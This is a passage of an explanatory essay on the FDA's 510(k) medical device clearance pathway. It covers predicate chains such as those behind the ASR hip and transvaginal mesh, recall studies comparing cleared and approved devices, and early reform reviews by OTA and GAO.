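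The FDA's *515 Project Status*, a table of the 26 types, lists final decisions dated from 2011 to 2019. Ten types stayed wholly in Class III, ten moved wholly to a lower class, and the FDA divided the other six by use or technology. It kept automated external defibrillators in Class III in 2015 and the metal hips in 2016, 22 years after it had ranked the hips as urgent. Also in 2016, it moved the spinal screws to a lower class, along with one of the other types it had called an unreasonably high risk in 1994, a device that uses electric current to drive drugs through the skin. For some types, then, the delay ended in a looser rule rather than a stricter one.

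Switching from regulations to orders does not seem to have sped up the process. The FDA settled seven types by regulation in 2011 and 2012, and 19 by order over the next seven years. The later types may have been harder, and the panel meetings took time. In 2014 the agency set a target of finishing by the second quarter of 2015, which it also missed. GAO closed its recommendation after the FDA completed the process in December 2019.

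No preamendment Class III type therefore appears to be still waiting for a decision in 2026. The FDA's table shows none open, and GAO's follow-up covers every Class III type that the agency had been allowed to clear. The FDA has not necessarily reviewed every old high-risk device individually, because the panels in the final round, like those of the 1970s, discussed types rather than individual manufacturers' products. Where a type moved to a lower class, new devices of that type still reach the market by comparison unless the FDA exempts them. The agency also says it may change any type's class again.

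### Why the upgrade stalled

The FDA never had a deadline for finishing the work. Even the 1990 deadlines covered only gathering information, confirming device classes and drawing up schedules. The agency missed those deadlines, and the work continued for another 24 years.

Congress also gave the FDA these duties without the staff to carry them out. Calling for approval applications on a widely sold device type could bring in many at once, a workload the FDA avoided by leaving the type alone. The FDA estimated that in fiscal 2005 each application cost about 48 times as much to review as a 510(k) filing.

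Delay also carried no penalty. When the FDA missed a date, the old devices stayed on sale and new equivalents kept coming to market. Manufacturers who preferred showing equivalence to seeking approval had no reason to hurry the agency. Congress could have changed this by ordering old Class III devices off the market unless the FDA had approved them by a certain date. That deadline might not have held either, since Congress had twice extended the one it set for food additives and would have faced similar pressure over pacemakers that patients needed.

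Shapiro instead thinks Congress asked for something no agency could do, because it was unrealistic to expect the FDA to write standards for hundreds of device types or to apply premarket approval widely. The Class II record supports him, since the agency produced hardly any standards even after many years. He is less convincing on Class III. The FDA settled 98 types in the fourteen years after it drew up its plan, and the last 26 in the decade after GAO's report, so it could decide what to do with old types when Congress and its auditors pressed it. It is harder to judge whether it could also have reviewed the devices themselves, because most of its decisions before 2009 either moved a type to a lower class or required approval for products that hardly anyone still sold. Both kinds of decision spared it most of the work that Congress had planned in 1976.

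## Chains of comparison from one device to the next

By the 2000s a new artificial hip could count as equivalent to one from before 1976 without anyone having compared the two. Its manufacturer compared it with a recent hip, which had been compared with a slightly older one, and so on back. These chains grew out of the FDA's early practice, not the 1976 law, and they allow a type of device to change a great deal in small steps.

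### How newer devices became predicates

The 1976 law tied equivalence to devices sold before it took effect. O'Reilly remembers that manufacturers ran short of usable products from that period, and that FDA reviewers soon began accepting newer ones as predicates. According to the Institute of Medicine, a company could claim that device A was equivalent to device B because the FDA had already found B equivalent to C and C to D, as long as the chain ended at a device from before 1976.

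The 1990 Act dropped that last condition, so neither the company nor the reviewer has to trace the chain of comparisons back to its first device. Devices that went through premarket approval cannot be predicates.

The Act also settled how to treat devices that improved on their predicates. Read literally, the 1976 law would have kept out a device whose manufacturer claimed it was safer or more effective than the old one. The FDA thought this would block progress, so it accepted devices at least as good as their predicates, and Congress adopted that reading in 1990. The Institute calls this a test of "noninferiority", a term from drug trials. It also notes that the Act does not require companies to keep up with the state of the art, since they may cite any lawfully marketed device that suits their case.

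Each clearance binds the FDA as a precedent unless the agency rescinds it or takes the device off the market. Shapiro, the industry lawyer, compares the system to the common law, in which each ruling builds on earlier ones. If the FDA has already examined a new feature on one company's device, a competitor with a similar feature has to provide data only on the difference between the two. He considers this a strength of the pathway because reviewers do not have to examine the same feature from scratch.

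Chains also branch, because companies cite several predicates when combining features that the FDA has cleared only in separate devices, or when claiming more than one use. Each comparison must meet the whole legal test. In a sample of 200 clearances from 2013 and 2014, Shapiro counted 393 cited predicates, or about two per device. If every device had two, it could have more than a thousand ancestors ten generations back, although in practice the number is smaller because companies often cite the same products.

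### Withdrawn devices as predicates

Only action by the FDA or a court bars a device from serving as a predicate, and such action is rare because manufacturers start almost all recalls themselves. According to Shapiro, the FDA has issued only a handful of mandatory recall orders. A competitor can therefore still cite a device as a predicate after its manufacturer has stopped selling it because it injures patients.

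In February 2012 Jeffrey Shuren, the head of the FDA's device center, told Bloomberg News that the law obliged the center to clear devices that cited an eligible predicate. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported the remark in *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). Shuren overstated the obligation, since a new device must still meet the other requirements for clearance. But the FDA could not reject a predicate just because it had performed badly.

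The agency does have other ways to deal with a bad predicate, and Shapiro lists several:

- Reviewers can ask for data on a problem that doctors have reported with earlier devices of the same type.
- They can define the intended use narrowly. In one case the FDA refused to compare a device that extracts cells from fat with devices that extract them from blood and bone marrow, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2013.
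- The FDA can move a whole device type to Class III.
- It can rescind a clearance. By 2014 it had done so about 100 times since the program began, because of gross safety problems, procedural irregularities or fraudulent data. The legal basis for these rescissions was uncertain.

All of these depend on someone at the FDA noticing the problem first. A hundred rescissions is also very few for a program that clears about 3,000 devices a year.

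### The arithmetic of predicate creep

Predicate creep is the build-up of small differences along a chain of comparisons. Suppose the first device fails in 2% of users, and each new device fails a tenth more often than its predicate without anyone detecting the change. After ten links, the failure rate is 2% × 1.1¹⁰, or about 5.2%.

| Links from the first device | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% |
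| 1 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 5.2% |

The law does not allow any of these steps, because a device that fails 2.2% of the time is not as safe and effective as one that fails 2.0% of the time. So the drift in the table can happen only if reviewers do not see the difference.

A rise in failure rate from 2.0% to 2.2% between one device and the next could easily be missed. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 80,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. No device maker would run such a trial, and most 510(k) filings contain no clinical data at all. Comparing the tenth device directly with the first would take only about 530 patients in each group, because the difference would be larger. The FDA gave up that direct comparison when it accepted chains.

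The example also assumes that every change is for the worse, but manufacturers often fix faults. If each new device failed 5% less often than its predicate, the failure rate would fall from 2% to 1.2% after ten links. If failure rates rose and fell at random from one device to the next, the average over many chains would stay near 2%, although some chains would end up much worse. For a whole device type to get worse, something such as cheaper materials or use in harder-to-treat patients has to push most changes in that direction.

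Laboratory tests can also pick up differences that clinical trials would miss. A strength test on a few dozen samples may expose a weak material when a trial would need thousands of patients to do so. Successive devices are therefore most likely to drift in properties that nobody tests, or that appear only after years in the body.

Drug researchers call the same effect "biocreep". A noninferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a margin set in advance. If each drug that passes becomes the comparator for the next, small losses within the margin can add up until the latest drug is hardly better than a placebo. Researchers guard against this by comparing new drugs with the best established treatment and basing the margin on how much that treatment outperformed a placebo. These safeguards are hard to apply to devices because nobody measured how well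 many early predicates worked.

Even a proper noninferiority trial can miss a difference that matters to patients. Innolitics' *CORMET HIP RESURFACING SYSTEM* summarizes the main study of a metal-on-metal hip device that went through premarket approval. Researchers compared 1,148 procedures with 349 earlier ones using a ceramic hip. After two years, 86.0% of the new procedures and 87.5% of the old ones met a combined measure of success. Allowing for chance, the new device could have been up to 6.3 percentage points worse, within the permitted 8, so it passed. But surgeons operated again on 7.9% of the patients in the main group, against 1.9% of those with the ceramic hip.

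### The ASR hip

The best-known chain led to DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, New England Journal of Medicine, 2013) traces the implant's predicates.

The FDA cleared the ASR XL on 2 July 2008, 86 days after it received the filing. Innolitics' *K080991 · DePuy Orthopaedics, Inc.*, a copy of the clearance file, lists seven predicates. Two were earlier ASR cups, one was a competitor's metal hip, and the rest were stems and the adapters that join the ball to the stem. DePuy provided no clinical data and told the FDA that the change was "simply being made to add additional cup sizes". The new metal balls were 57 to 63 millimeters across, while the largest cleared with the first ASR cup was 55.

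In September 2008, two months after the clearance, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were replacing the device at a high rate. DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients had needed a second operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the hip worldwide the same year. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) puts the recall in the middle of three grades, so studies that count only the most serious recalls would leave it out.

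Ardaugh and colleagues traced the chain back more than five decades, through 95 devices, to three metal hips from before 1976: the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Manufacturers had stopped selling all three long before 2008 because, according to the article, patients needed repeat surgery far more often than with other hips. The company could still rely on the chain because it needed only predicates that were lawfully marketed.

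The authors also call the ASR XL a case of "split predicate", because no earlier device had combined its features. They use the term more loosely than the FDA, whose ban on split predicates applies only when the devices have different intended uses. The ASR's predicates were all parts of hip replacements. The criticism is still reasonable, because tests of a ball, a coating and a cup in separate devices may not reveal how the three wear together.

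The long ancestry doesn't show where the fault came from. The 95 devices include 52 cups and 15 balls and sleeves. Most of the others seem to be stems, which have little to do with how a metal ball wears against a metal cup. The FDA cleared the basic ASR cup in 2005, before DePuy filed for the larger sizes. If reviewers made a mistake, they may have made it then or much earlier.

Shapiro thinks we can learn little about comparison as a method from cases like this, because these hips were among the old Class III types for which the FDA had not yet called for approval applications. He calls that a transitional problem. But the transition lasted until 2016, and in that time the ASR reached patients after being tested only by comparison with older devices.

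Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have caught the problem, since Australian data showed an excess of repeat operations after nine months. That seems plausible, although the Cormet study shows that a device can pass a trial despite a similar excess. Redberg said in an article from her university, UCSF (2013), that even premarket approval does not always involve randomized trials, and she wanted both the approval process and the trials.

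### Surgical mesh

Surgical mesh was in Class II, so Shapiro's point about unfinished work on Class III does not apply to it. Surgeons use mesh to support weak tissue. They commonly used it to repair hernias before they began placing it through the vagina to treat stress urinary incontinence and pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs such as the bladder or uterus drop against the vaginal wall.

The chain began with Mersilene, a polyester hernia mesh from before 1976. In 1996 the FDA cleared Boston Scientific's ProteGen sling for incontinence. According to the review article *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*, ProteGen's predicate was Mersilene, which nobody had tested in the pelvic floor. The FDA accepted a comparison between two quite different parts of the body. It was stricter in the later case about cells from fat and blood, so the rules allowed it to refuse.

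Boston Scientific recalled its ProteGen sling in March 1999. The FDA had found more erosion through the vaginal wall than expected and said the sling did "not appear to function as intended", according to a 2010 journal article by Lewis Wall and Douglas Brown. The article is quoted in *Transvaginal Mesh Recalls & Discontinued Products*, a page on Drugwatch, a site that follows mesh lawsuits. But the FDA had already cleared other slings that relied on ProteGen, and the recall did not affect their clearance. According to Mesh Medical Device News Desk's *ProteGen*, dozens of devices relied on it directly or through a chain of other devices, although that number is hard to confirm.

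Surgeons then began using mesh to treat prolapse. *The international discussion and the new regulations concerning transvaginal mesh implants* explains that they saw prolapse as a kind of hernia and were encouraged by good results with incontinence slings. The FDA cleared the first mesh designed for prolapse in 2001, according to *The Role of Vaginal Mesh Procedures in Pelvic Organ Prolapse Surgery*, and companies later developed about 100 synthetic products. Under guidance from 1999, manufacturers had to report how much force would tear or burst a mesh, but not how it stood up to repeated strain. Little was known then about the mechanics of the pelvic floor, so reviewers had no good way to judge which properties mattered.

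The FDA warned doctors and patients about complications in October 2008. In 2014 it proposed moving mesh for transvaginal prolapse repair to Class III, and it made the change final in 2016, after which manufacturers had to apply for approval. In April 2019, twenty years after the ProteGen recall, the FDA ordered the companies still selling these products to stop. After reviewing the last of the longer studies it had ordered, the FDA still held that the benefits did not justify the risks. The mesh carried added risks, such as erosion, compared with repair using the patient's own tissue.

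The 2016 change left incontinence slings in Class II, although *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* describes it as covering all transvaginal mesh. In September 2020 the FDA again cleared Ethicon's TVT slings by comparison with earlier devices (FDA, 2020).

Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, mapped the chains behind all 77 products that the FDA cleared under the label "surgical mesh" from 2013 to 2015. For the 74 that named their predicates, they traced the chains back as far as FDA records allowed. Most of these meshes cited a single predicate, but the median mesh had 33 ancestors, and one had 165. Fifty-two of the 74 led back to a mesh from before 1976. The other chains ended at a device whose predicates the FDA had not published. One mesh, Mersilene, had 183 descendants.

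There was little evidence for the most-used ancestors. Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each. Two of them predated the 1976 law, and six others had no public FDA summary. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no clinical data.

Manufacturers had recalled three of the ancestors for design or material flaws that caused serious harm, and 12 of the 74 new meshes (16%) descended from at least one of them. The manufacturers had sold these three for three to five years before the recalls, long enough for other companies to base new devices on them.

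ProteGen is not among the three. However, one of the eleven most-used ancestors is a Boston Scientific product named "Surgical Fabrics", which the FDA cleared in November 1996. The maker and year match ProteGen's, so this may be the same device under another name. If it is, more than 12 of the new meshes probably descend from a recalled device.

### Does a chain pass on a flaw?

Zargar and Carr conclude that regulators should stop using the 510(k) pathway for meshes and similar implants, but they admit that it is hard to tell how far design flaws pass from one device to the next. A company may cite a recalled mesh for its weave and use a different material, or cite it alongside six others.

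The 16% figure seems to reflect mostly how many ancestors each mesh has, and not a tendency to copy the recalled ones. The three recalled meshes were among 400 ancestors. If each new mesh had 33 ancestors drawn at random from that pool, about 23% of new meshes would have at least one of the three as an ancestor. This is a crude check, because companies do not choose predicates at random.

The slings show that a device can descend from a bad predicate and still do well. Mesh Medical Device News Desk traces one of Ethicon's slings, the TVT-O, to ProteGen. A version of the TVT-O was among the slings the FDA cleared in 2020, and surgeons generally regard slings of this kind as a success. Neither the hip study nor the mesh study showed that a flaw had passed down a chain. To do that, researchers would need to identify the shared feature and find that devices with it failed more often than similar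 devices without it.

Chains also help reviewers by letting them compare a device with current products rather than 1976 technology. In Shapiro's sample the median predicate was four and a half years old, and Zargar and Carr found a similar average for meshes. Companies have a reason to choose recent predicates because they must supply more data when the gap is larger. Old predicates remain useful for products that change little, such as condoms, or for a simple manual version of an automated device. Even so, the FDA proposed in 2018 to steer companies toward newer predicates.

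A newer predicate may resemble the new device more closely than an older one does, but doctors have had less time to find its faults. The recalled meshes had been on sale for about as long as a typical predicate has been when a company cites it. Registries that follow patients for years, like those in Australia and in England and Wales, would ease this problem by revealing faults sooner.

Zargar and Carr also propose that the FDA publish the full ancestry of each device, because the agency lists only the immediate predicates. Manufacturers could then check whether a predicate descends from a device that has since proved faulty. Reviewers would know from such a link which tests to ask for, although it would not show that the new device shares the fault.

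## What recall data show about devices cleared by comparison

The hip and mesh cases show that clearance by comparison can let harmful devices reach patients, but not how often it does. To estimate a rate, researchers have mostly counted recalls, because the FDA publishes them and anyone can look up how a recalled device reached the market. A recall may remove a product from use or only correct it. The FDA grades recalls by danger. Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, Class II means temporary or reversible harm, and Class III means harm is unlikely.

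### Sorting recalls by route to market

In 2011 Diana Zuckerman, a critic of the pathway who heads a health research center, and two co-authors published a study of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (Kramer et al., 2012) summarizes the results. Of 113 recalls, 80 (71%) involved devices that the FDA had cleared through the 510(k) pathway, and 8 involved devices exempt from review. The other 25 involved devices that went through premarket approval or another route. Thirteen of the 80 cleared devices were in Class III, which was supposed to require premarket approval.

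Zuckerman's team suggested that full approval might have revealed some of the risks sooner, though the trials might have been too small to detect these malfunctions. *Medical Device Regulation* (2012), a commentary on the review, instead found the data worrying because most of the recalled devices had not been considered high-risk when they entered the market.

Later studies found similar shares. According to HealthDay (2024), Claudia See and colleagues found that, of 157 heart devices with Class I recalls from 2013 to 2022, 71% had been cleared and 29% approved. These figures can't show that cleared devices are riskier, because nearly all reviewed devices are cleared.

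### A base-rate example

To compare the two routes, researchers need to know how many devices took each one. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) counted every device that the FDA cleared or approved from 2008 to 2017 and followed them to the end of 2019.

| Route | Devices | Devices with a Class I recall | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 28,246 | 216 | 0.8% |
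| Premarket approval | 310 | 16 | 5.2% |

Cleared devices made up 93% of those with a Class I recall (216 of 232), but they also made up 99% of all the devices, so an approved device was almost seven times as likely to have a Class I recall as a cleared one. After allowing for time on the market, the estimated ratio was 7.3 for Class I recalls and 2.7 for recalls of any grade. The pattern also holds among heart devices, where 70 of 3,785 cleared devices (1.8%) and 11 of 115 approved ones (9.6%) had Class I recalls.

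These figures do not show that clearance is the safer route. Approved devices are high-risk by definition, and a faulty pacemaker is more likely to kill someone than a faulty bandage. The FDA also requires post-sale studies more often for approved devices, so their faults may be more likely to be found.

The result also depends on what counts as one device. Day and colleagues (2016) concluded that cleared orthopedic devices were recalled 11.5 times as often as approved ones. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* shows that this figure comes from the 20 companies with the most recalls, which had 1,461 recalls for 8,202 clearances and 121 recalls for 7,789 approvals. The full data set contained 19,139 approvals over 21 years, or about 900 a year, while Dubin and colleagues counted only about 31 a year.

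Dubin and colleagues think the difference arose because Day's team included "supplements", the filings a manufacturer makes when it changes an approved device, while Dubin's study counted only original approvals. Leaving out supplements makes approved devices look worse, because a manufacturer that significantly changes a cleared device must file a new 510(k) notification, which adds another device to the cleared total. A changed approved device stays a single entry, and any recall the change causes counts against the original.

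If each approved device counted as about seven devices, the two Class I recall rates would be equal. Earlier studies found medians between 6.5 and 50 supplements per device, so counting every supplement as a device could easily reverse the result. But that would overcount devices, since some supplements only change a label. The recall data therefore don't show which route has the higher rate, even before adjusting for differences in device risk.

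Approved devices can also change a good deal in small steps, so full approval does not rule out something like predicate creep. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin et al., 2023) found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall.

### Recalls after full approval

Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices*, studied only approved devices, using a sample of 193 therapeutic devices that the FDA approved from 2014 to 2023. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that 68 of them (35.2%) had serious recalls by July 2025 and 20 (10.4%) had at least one Class I recall.

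The Class I rate is about twice the rate that Dubin and colleagues found for approved devices, perhaps partly because Mooghali and colleagues left out diagnostic products. Almost a quarter of the approved devices in the earlier study were microbiology and pathology products, and none of those had a Class I recall. Device type also mattered in the newer sample, where life-supporting or life-sustaining devices made up 31% of all devices but, going by the published percentages, 14 of the 20 with Class I recalls.

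Most of these recalls (72%) had causes that existed before approval, and flawed design or selection was the most common reason. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, while the main trials followed patients for a median of six to nine months. So the faults were often present during review, but the trials were too short or too small to reveal them.

Devices tested without a comparison group had the highest rate of Class I recalls, 33%, compared with 6% for those tested against a group treated at the same time. But the percentages imply that only about nine devices had no comparison group. Most other features of the device, its trial and its review were not significantly linked to recalls, and the authors concluded that premarket evaluation alone is a limited guide to later safety.

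Mooghali's study weakens the idea that full approval would have prevented most recalls of cleared devices. It doesn't show that approval achieves nothing, because it has no comparison with similar devices that skipped the trials and leaves out any device that a company abandoned or the FDA rejected because of poor trial results.

### Devices that cite recalled predicates

Two studies published in JAMA in January 2023 compared cleared devices with one another, rather than with approved devices, to test whether the choice of predicate was linked to later recalls.

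*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) examined 156 cleared devices that had Class I recalls from 2017 to 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44.1%) had cited a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Manufacturers had used 104 of the recalled devices as predicates for 265 newer ones. For 50 of the 104, at least one of those newer devices also had a Class I recall.

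The 44.1% figure, like Zuckerman's 71%, describes only recalled devices. To judge it, we would need to know how often devices without recalls cite predicates that had Class I recalls. To address this, Kadakia and colleagues matched predicates that had Class I recalls with similar ones that didn't, and followed the devices based on each. Devices whose predicates had Class I recalls were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves (95% confidence interval, 3.59 to 11.40).

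That is a large relative difference, but Class I recalls are rare. If the matched devices had them at the 0.8% rate that Dubin and colleagues found, a risk 6.4 times as high would be about 5%, and about 95 in 100 devices with a recalled predicate would have no Class I recall.

The main source of doubt is what else the two generations have in common, which the wide interval does not account for. A company often cites its own earlier model, made in the same factory from the same parts, and one bad part could lead to recalls of both. Some kinds of device are also harder to make reliably. Matching can reduce these differences but rarely removes them. In a press release that Medical Xpress (2023) carried, Kadakia said that using unsafe devices as the basis for new ones "increases future risks to patient safety". The study supports a strong association, but it cannot show that a different choice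 of predicate would have prevented the later recall.

The larger study, led by Alexander Everhart, covered 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. The team used software to extract the cited predicates from public documents, then linked them to recalls up to the end of 2020. They looked for Class I or Class II recalls, which 4,007 of the devices (11.4%) had. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of the predicates added to the chance of a recall.

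Only 6.1% of the devices cited a predicate with an ongoing recall, and 0.8% cited predicates with three or more. Devices in the 0.8% group were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had no ongoing recalls (confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8 points). Devices that cited more predicates also had somewhat more recalls. The University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* suggests that new combinations of existing devices can affect safety in unexpected ways, which was also the worry about the ASR hip.

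Even if the link with recalled predicates were entirely causal, a ban on citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls would have prevented less than 1% of the recalls in the study. The 0.8% of devices that cited such predicates comes to about 280, and a 9.3-point increase in their recall rate amounts to about 26 extra recalls out of 4,007.

### Older predicates and fewer recalls

Everhart's team found that devices citing older predicates (the earlier products they were compared with) had fewer recalls, although critics often complain that the pathway lets companies compare new products with very old ones. When the newest predicate a device cited was older by one standard deviation (a usual measure of spread), the chance of recall was about 0.8 percentage points lower, or about 106 recalls per 1,000 devices instead of 114.

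The team attributes this to doctors and manufacturers knowing less about the safety of newer predicates, which may have undiscovered faults. That explanation fits the history of the recalled meshes and the 2.6-year median delay for approved devices. In Everhart's sample, the newest predicate was on average only 3.6 years old.

The kind of product could also explain the pattern. Companies that sell simple products with stable designs can keep citing old predicates, while makers of complex, fast-changing equipment cite recent ones. Even comparing devices within one medical specialty might not remove this difference. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* that recall rates within plastic surgery ranged from 4.1% for lasers and similar equipment to 14.6% for implants and fixation hardware, although the implant and hardware group contained only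 41 devices.

The finding concerns only the newest predicate in each filing, so a filing that cites a product from the 1970s alongside one from two years ago would count as having a recent predicate. The effect is also small. One complaint about old predicates is that they let companies keep selling outdated technology. The study does not test this, because recall counts don't capture devices that work reliably but less well than newer alternatives.

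It counts against the idea that newer predicates are generally safer. Limiting predicate age, without other changes, could push companies toward products with shorter safety records. If the team's explanation is right, reviewers should care less about a predicate's age than about how many patients have used it, for how long, and whether anyone monitored them.

### Objections to the 2023 studies

The FDA responded to Kadakia's study by comparing "less than 150" recalls "over 5 years" with the more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the pathway (Herper, 2023, *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*). This gives a recall rate of about 0.1%, which is too low because it divides five years of recalls by clearances from a much longer period. Dubin and colleagues followed the same devices over time and found a rate of 0.8%. The FDA was right that the absolute risk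 is low, though Zuckerman replied that the problem was ongoing and relatively easy to identify.

Eric Henry, a regulatory adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, raised more detailed objections in Schmitt's (2023) interview, *Expert: Studies linking recalled 510(k) devices to problematic predicate products*. He pointed out that many recalls are corrections, after which the product is safe again, and said researchers should be concerned only with Class I recalls. This applies to Everhart's study, which counted Class I and Class II recalls together, but not to Kadakia's.

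Henry also said that a predicate may be recalled after the new device has been cleared. Neither the company nor the reviewer could have known about that recall at the time, and a ban on recalled predicates would not have stopped the clearance. This objection matters most for Kadakia's study, although the study describes the recall histories as "known". It matters less for Everhart's, which looked at recalls still ongoing among the cited predicates. Looking at ongoing recalls also answers some of Henry's point about resolved problems, since the company and the FDA have not yet closed them.

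Everhart's proposal goes partway toward Henry's position. Companies don't have to disclose that a predicate has an ongoing recall. Everhart wants them to disclose it and explain why their device does not share the problem. That would help when the predicate's fault lay in a part that the new device lacks. MedTech Dive reported that his team said regulators would have to weigh several factors before changing which predicates companies may cite, while Kadakia's team called for stronger safeguards.

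The link could be useful to reviewers even if it isn't causal. A recalled predicate may only indicate that the product is hard to make or that the company has weak quality control, but either would be a good reason to ask for more evidence. Refusing the predicate is harder to justify, because the company might cite another one and sell the same device.

### What a recall count leaves out

A study of Class I and Class II recalls counts each one equally, though recalls vary enormously in importance. Dhawan and colleagues list a Class II recall of two laser machines whose labels lacked a required danger symbol. Another Class II recall covered about 288,000 packs of sutures, after a machine fault left holes in the packaging. Dubin and colleagues contrast the ASR hip, a Class II recall, with a surgical stapler cleared in the same year, whose Class I recall had much less effect on public health.

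Some harmful products are never recalled. Bayer withdrew Essure, a permanent birth control implant, without a recall. Laparoscopic morcellators, surgical tools that cut up tissue inside the body, can spread cancerous cells, but the FDA responded with warnings and guidance rather than a formal recall.

Recalls also depend on people reporting problems. The FDA collects reports of injuries and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE, but many are incomplete or inaccurate. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study by Alyssa Zhou and colleagues of 6,308 reports in which manufacturers grouped many events together, covering 159,503 events between 2019 and 2025. Of these reports, 57% identified no problem with the device or its use, and 55% missed the FDA's 30-day deadline. Manufacturers also filled in some forms wrongly, which left 11,902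 events out of the count. Class III devices accounted for 91% of the events, so these errors mostly affect information about high-risk products.

Many cleared devices may go unstudied. A 2025 survey of the literature, *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, cites research that found published studies for only 17.5% of a random sample of 1,000 cleared devices. A device with few recalls may be safe, or it may have few users, or the injuries it causes may look like ordinary complications of the disease. Among the approved devices that Mooghali and colleagues studied, serious recalls were more common for those with a required follow-up study (40.0%) than for the rest (22.6%). This may be because the FDA orders studies of the riskier devices, or because the studies uncover faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. If the second explanation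 is right, better monitoring would raise the recall rate while making patients safer.

GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) also calls for the FDA and its parent department to address limitations in their oversight of the recall process.

### From recalls to harm

Dhawan and colleagues found that 11.1% of the 48,376 devices cleared from 2008 to 2023 had at least one recall, close to the figures from Dubin's and Everhart's teams. Fewer than 1% of cleared devices had a Class I recall. These rates are consistent with the Institute of Medicine's view that there was no public health crisis, but they cannot confirm it.

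To estimate harm from recall data, researchers would need to know how many patients used each device, how many were injured, and how many of those injuries the alternative treatment would have avoided. Recall databases count devices. One clearance can cover a product that a few hospitals buy or one that surgeons implant in tens of thousands of people, so a low recall rate can coexist with many injuries. The mesh and tissue-based grafts in Dhawan's sample had a recall rate of 10.8%, about average for all cleared devices, even though mesh placed through the vagina has injured thousands of women.

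The data also can't show how many injuries full approval would have prevented. A fair test would compare similar devices, some cleared by comparison and others approved after trials, and follow the patients who received them. Few such natural experiments exist, because the FDA usually assigns a whole device type to one route. The FDA's late calls for approval of old Class III devices could provide some, since the same type of product was cleared before the change and approved after it. But many companies left the market instead of applying, which would make the remaining products look better than the ones they replaced.

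Researchers are starting to use injury and malfunction reports as well as recalls. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (2026) describes using language models to extract predicates and test methods from clearance documents and link them to adverse-event reports. The extracted predicates matched an earlier data set 99% of the time, and the other features agreed with human readers about 80% of the time. With this method, researchers can study thousands of filings without reading each one. The injury reports still omit many events and don't show how many patients used the device without trouble.

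## Attempts to reform or replace the pathway, 1984 to 2026

Federal auditors and advisers questioned the 510(k) pathway long before researchers began counting recalls. Over the past four decades, they, an outside expert committee and the FDA itself have proposed tightening or replacing its comparison test. Congress amended the device law in 1990, 1997 and 2012 but kept the test each time.

### Two early reviews

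In early 1982 a Senate committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical subjects, how federal policy was affecting device makers. Some members of Congress feared that the 1976 law was holding back innovation and hurting small companies. The office's *Federal Policies and the Medical Devices Industry* (1984) reported that nobody had documented substantial harm to the industry. A third of the manufacturers in a 1981 survey had entered the business after the law passed, and 80% were optimistic about the next decade, although almost half called federal regulation a major problem. Small companies spent more per employee on compliance than large ones.

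The agency thought this result was perhaps unsurprising, because the FDA had not yet put major parts of the law into effect. The agency also could not tell whether the law protected patients, since nobody was systematically collecting information on device problems. By the end of fiscal 1981 the FDA had found only about 300 of 17,000 new products not substantially equivalent, which sent them on to a fuller review.

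The agency listed several options for Congress without choosing among them. Congress could keep the 1976 design and adjust the details, exclude some device types from regulation based on their risk, or rewrite the law to match what the FDA was already doing.

Four years later Henry Waxman, who chaired a House health subcommittee, asked GAO for a closer look because he was concerned that about 94% of the roughly 36,000 devices and modifications that had reached the market since the 1976 law had done so by comparison. GAO's *FDA's 510(k) Operations Could Be Improved* (1988) set out two readings of what Congress had meant by equivalence. Under the strict reading, any change in materials, design or energy source would send a device to premarket approval, while under the lenient reading only a change that could materially affect safety or effectiveness would. The catheter with a new polymer coating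 would need full approval under the strict reading, but could be cleared under the lenient one if tests showed that the polymer made no material difference.

The FDA followed the lenient reading, and GAO found its written policy generally adequate without saying which reading was legally correct. An early draft had called the policy generally consistent with the statute and its history, but the auditors removed that statement because they thought the legal question was beside the point. The FDA was less satisfied with the revised draft.

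The auditors also examined more than 1,000 filings to see whether reviewers followed the policy. They could not tell, because the files contained too little explanation of the decisions. They found that reviewers could read "same intended use" very broadly for diagnostic products. For example, the FDA had cleared a test for legionnaires' disease, which nobody had identified before 1976, because tests for other respiratory diseases were on sale by that year.

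The FDA had to clear a new device if it worked as well as a product from before 1976, even if other products on the market worked better. GAO's main proposal was to require a predicate that was currently on sale, so that the FDA could reject devices that worked less well than current ones. GAO also suggested that Congress clarify how far reviewers should look into safety and find another way to regulate Class II devices. The FDA had estimated that one performance standard took 40 staff-years to write. At that rate, standards for the roughly 930 device types in Class II would have taken about 37,000 staff-years.

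GAO was blunter in its November 1989 testimony, *The Public Health at Risk*. It called the FDA's premarket reviews inadequate and the basis for comparison outdated, and said the statute needed to define equivalence.

### The 1990 Act and the lenient reading

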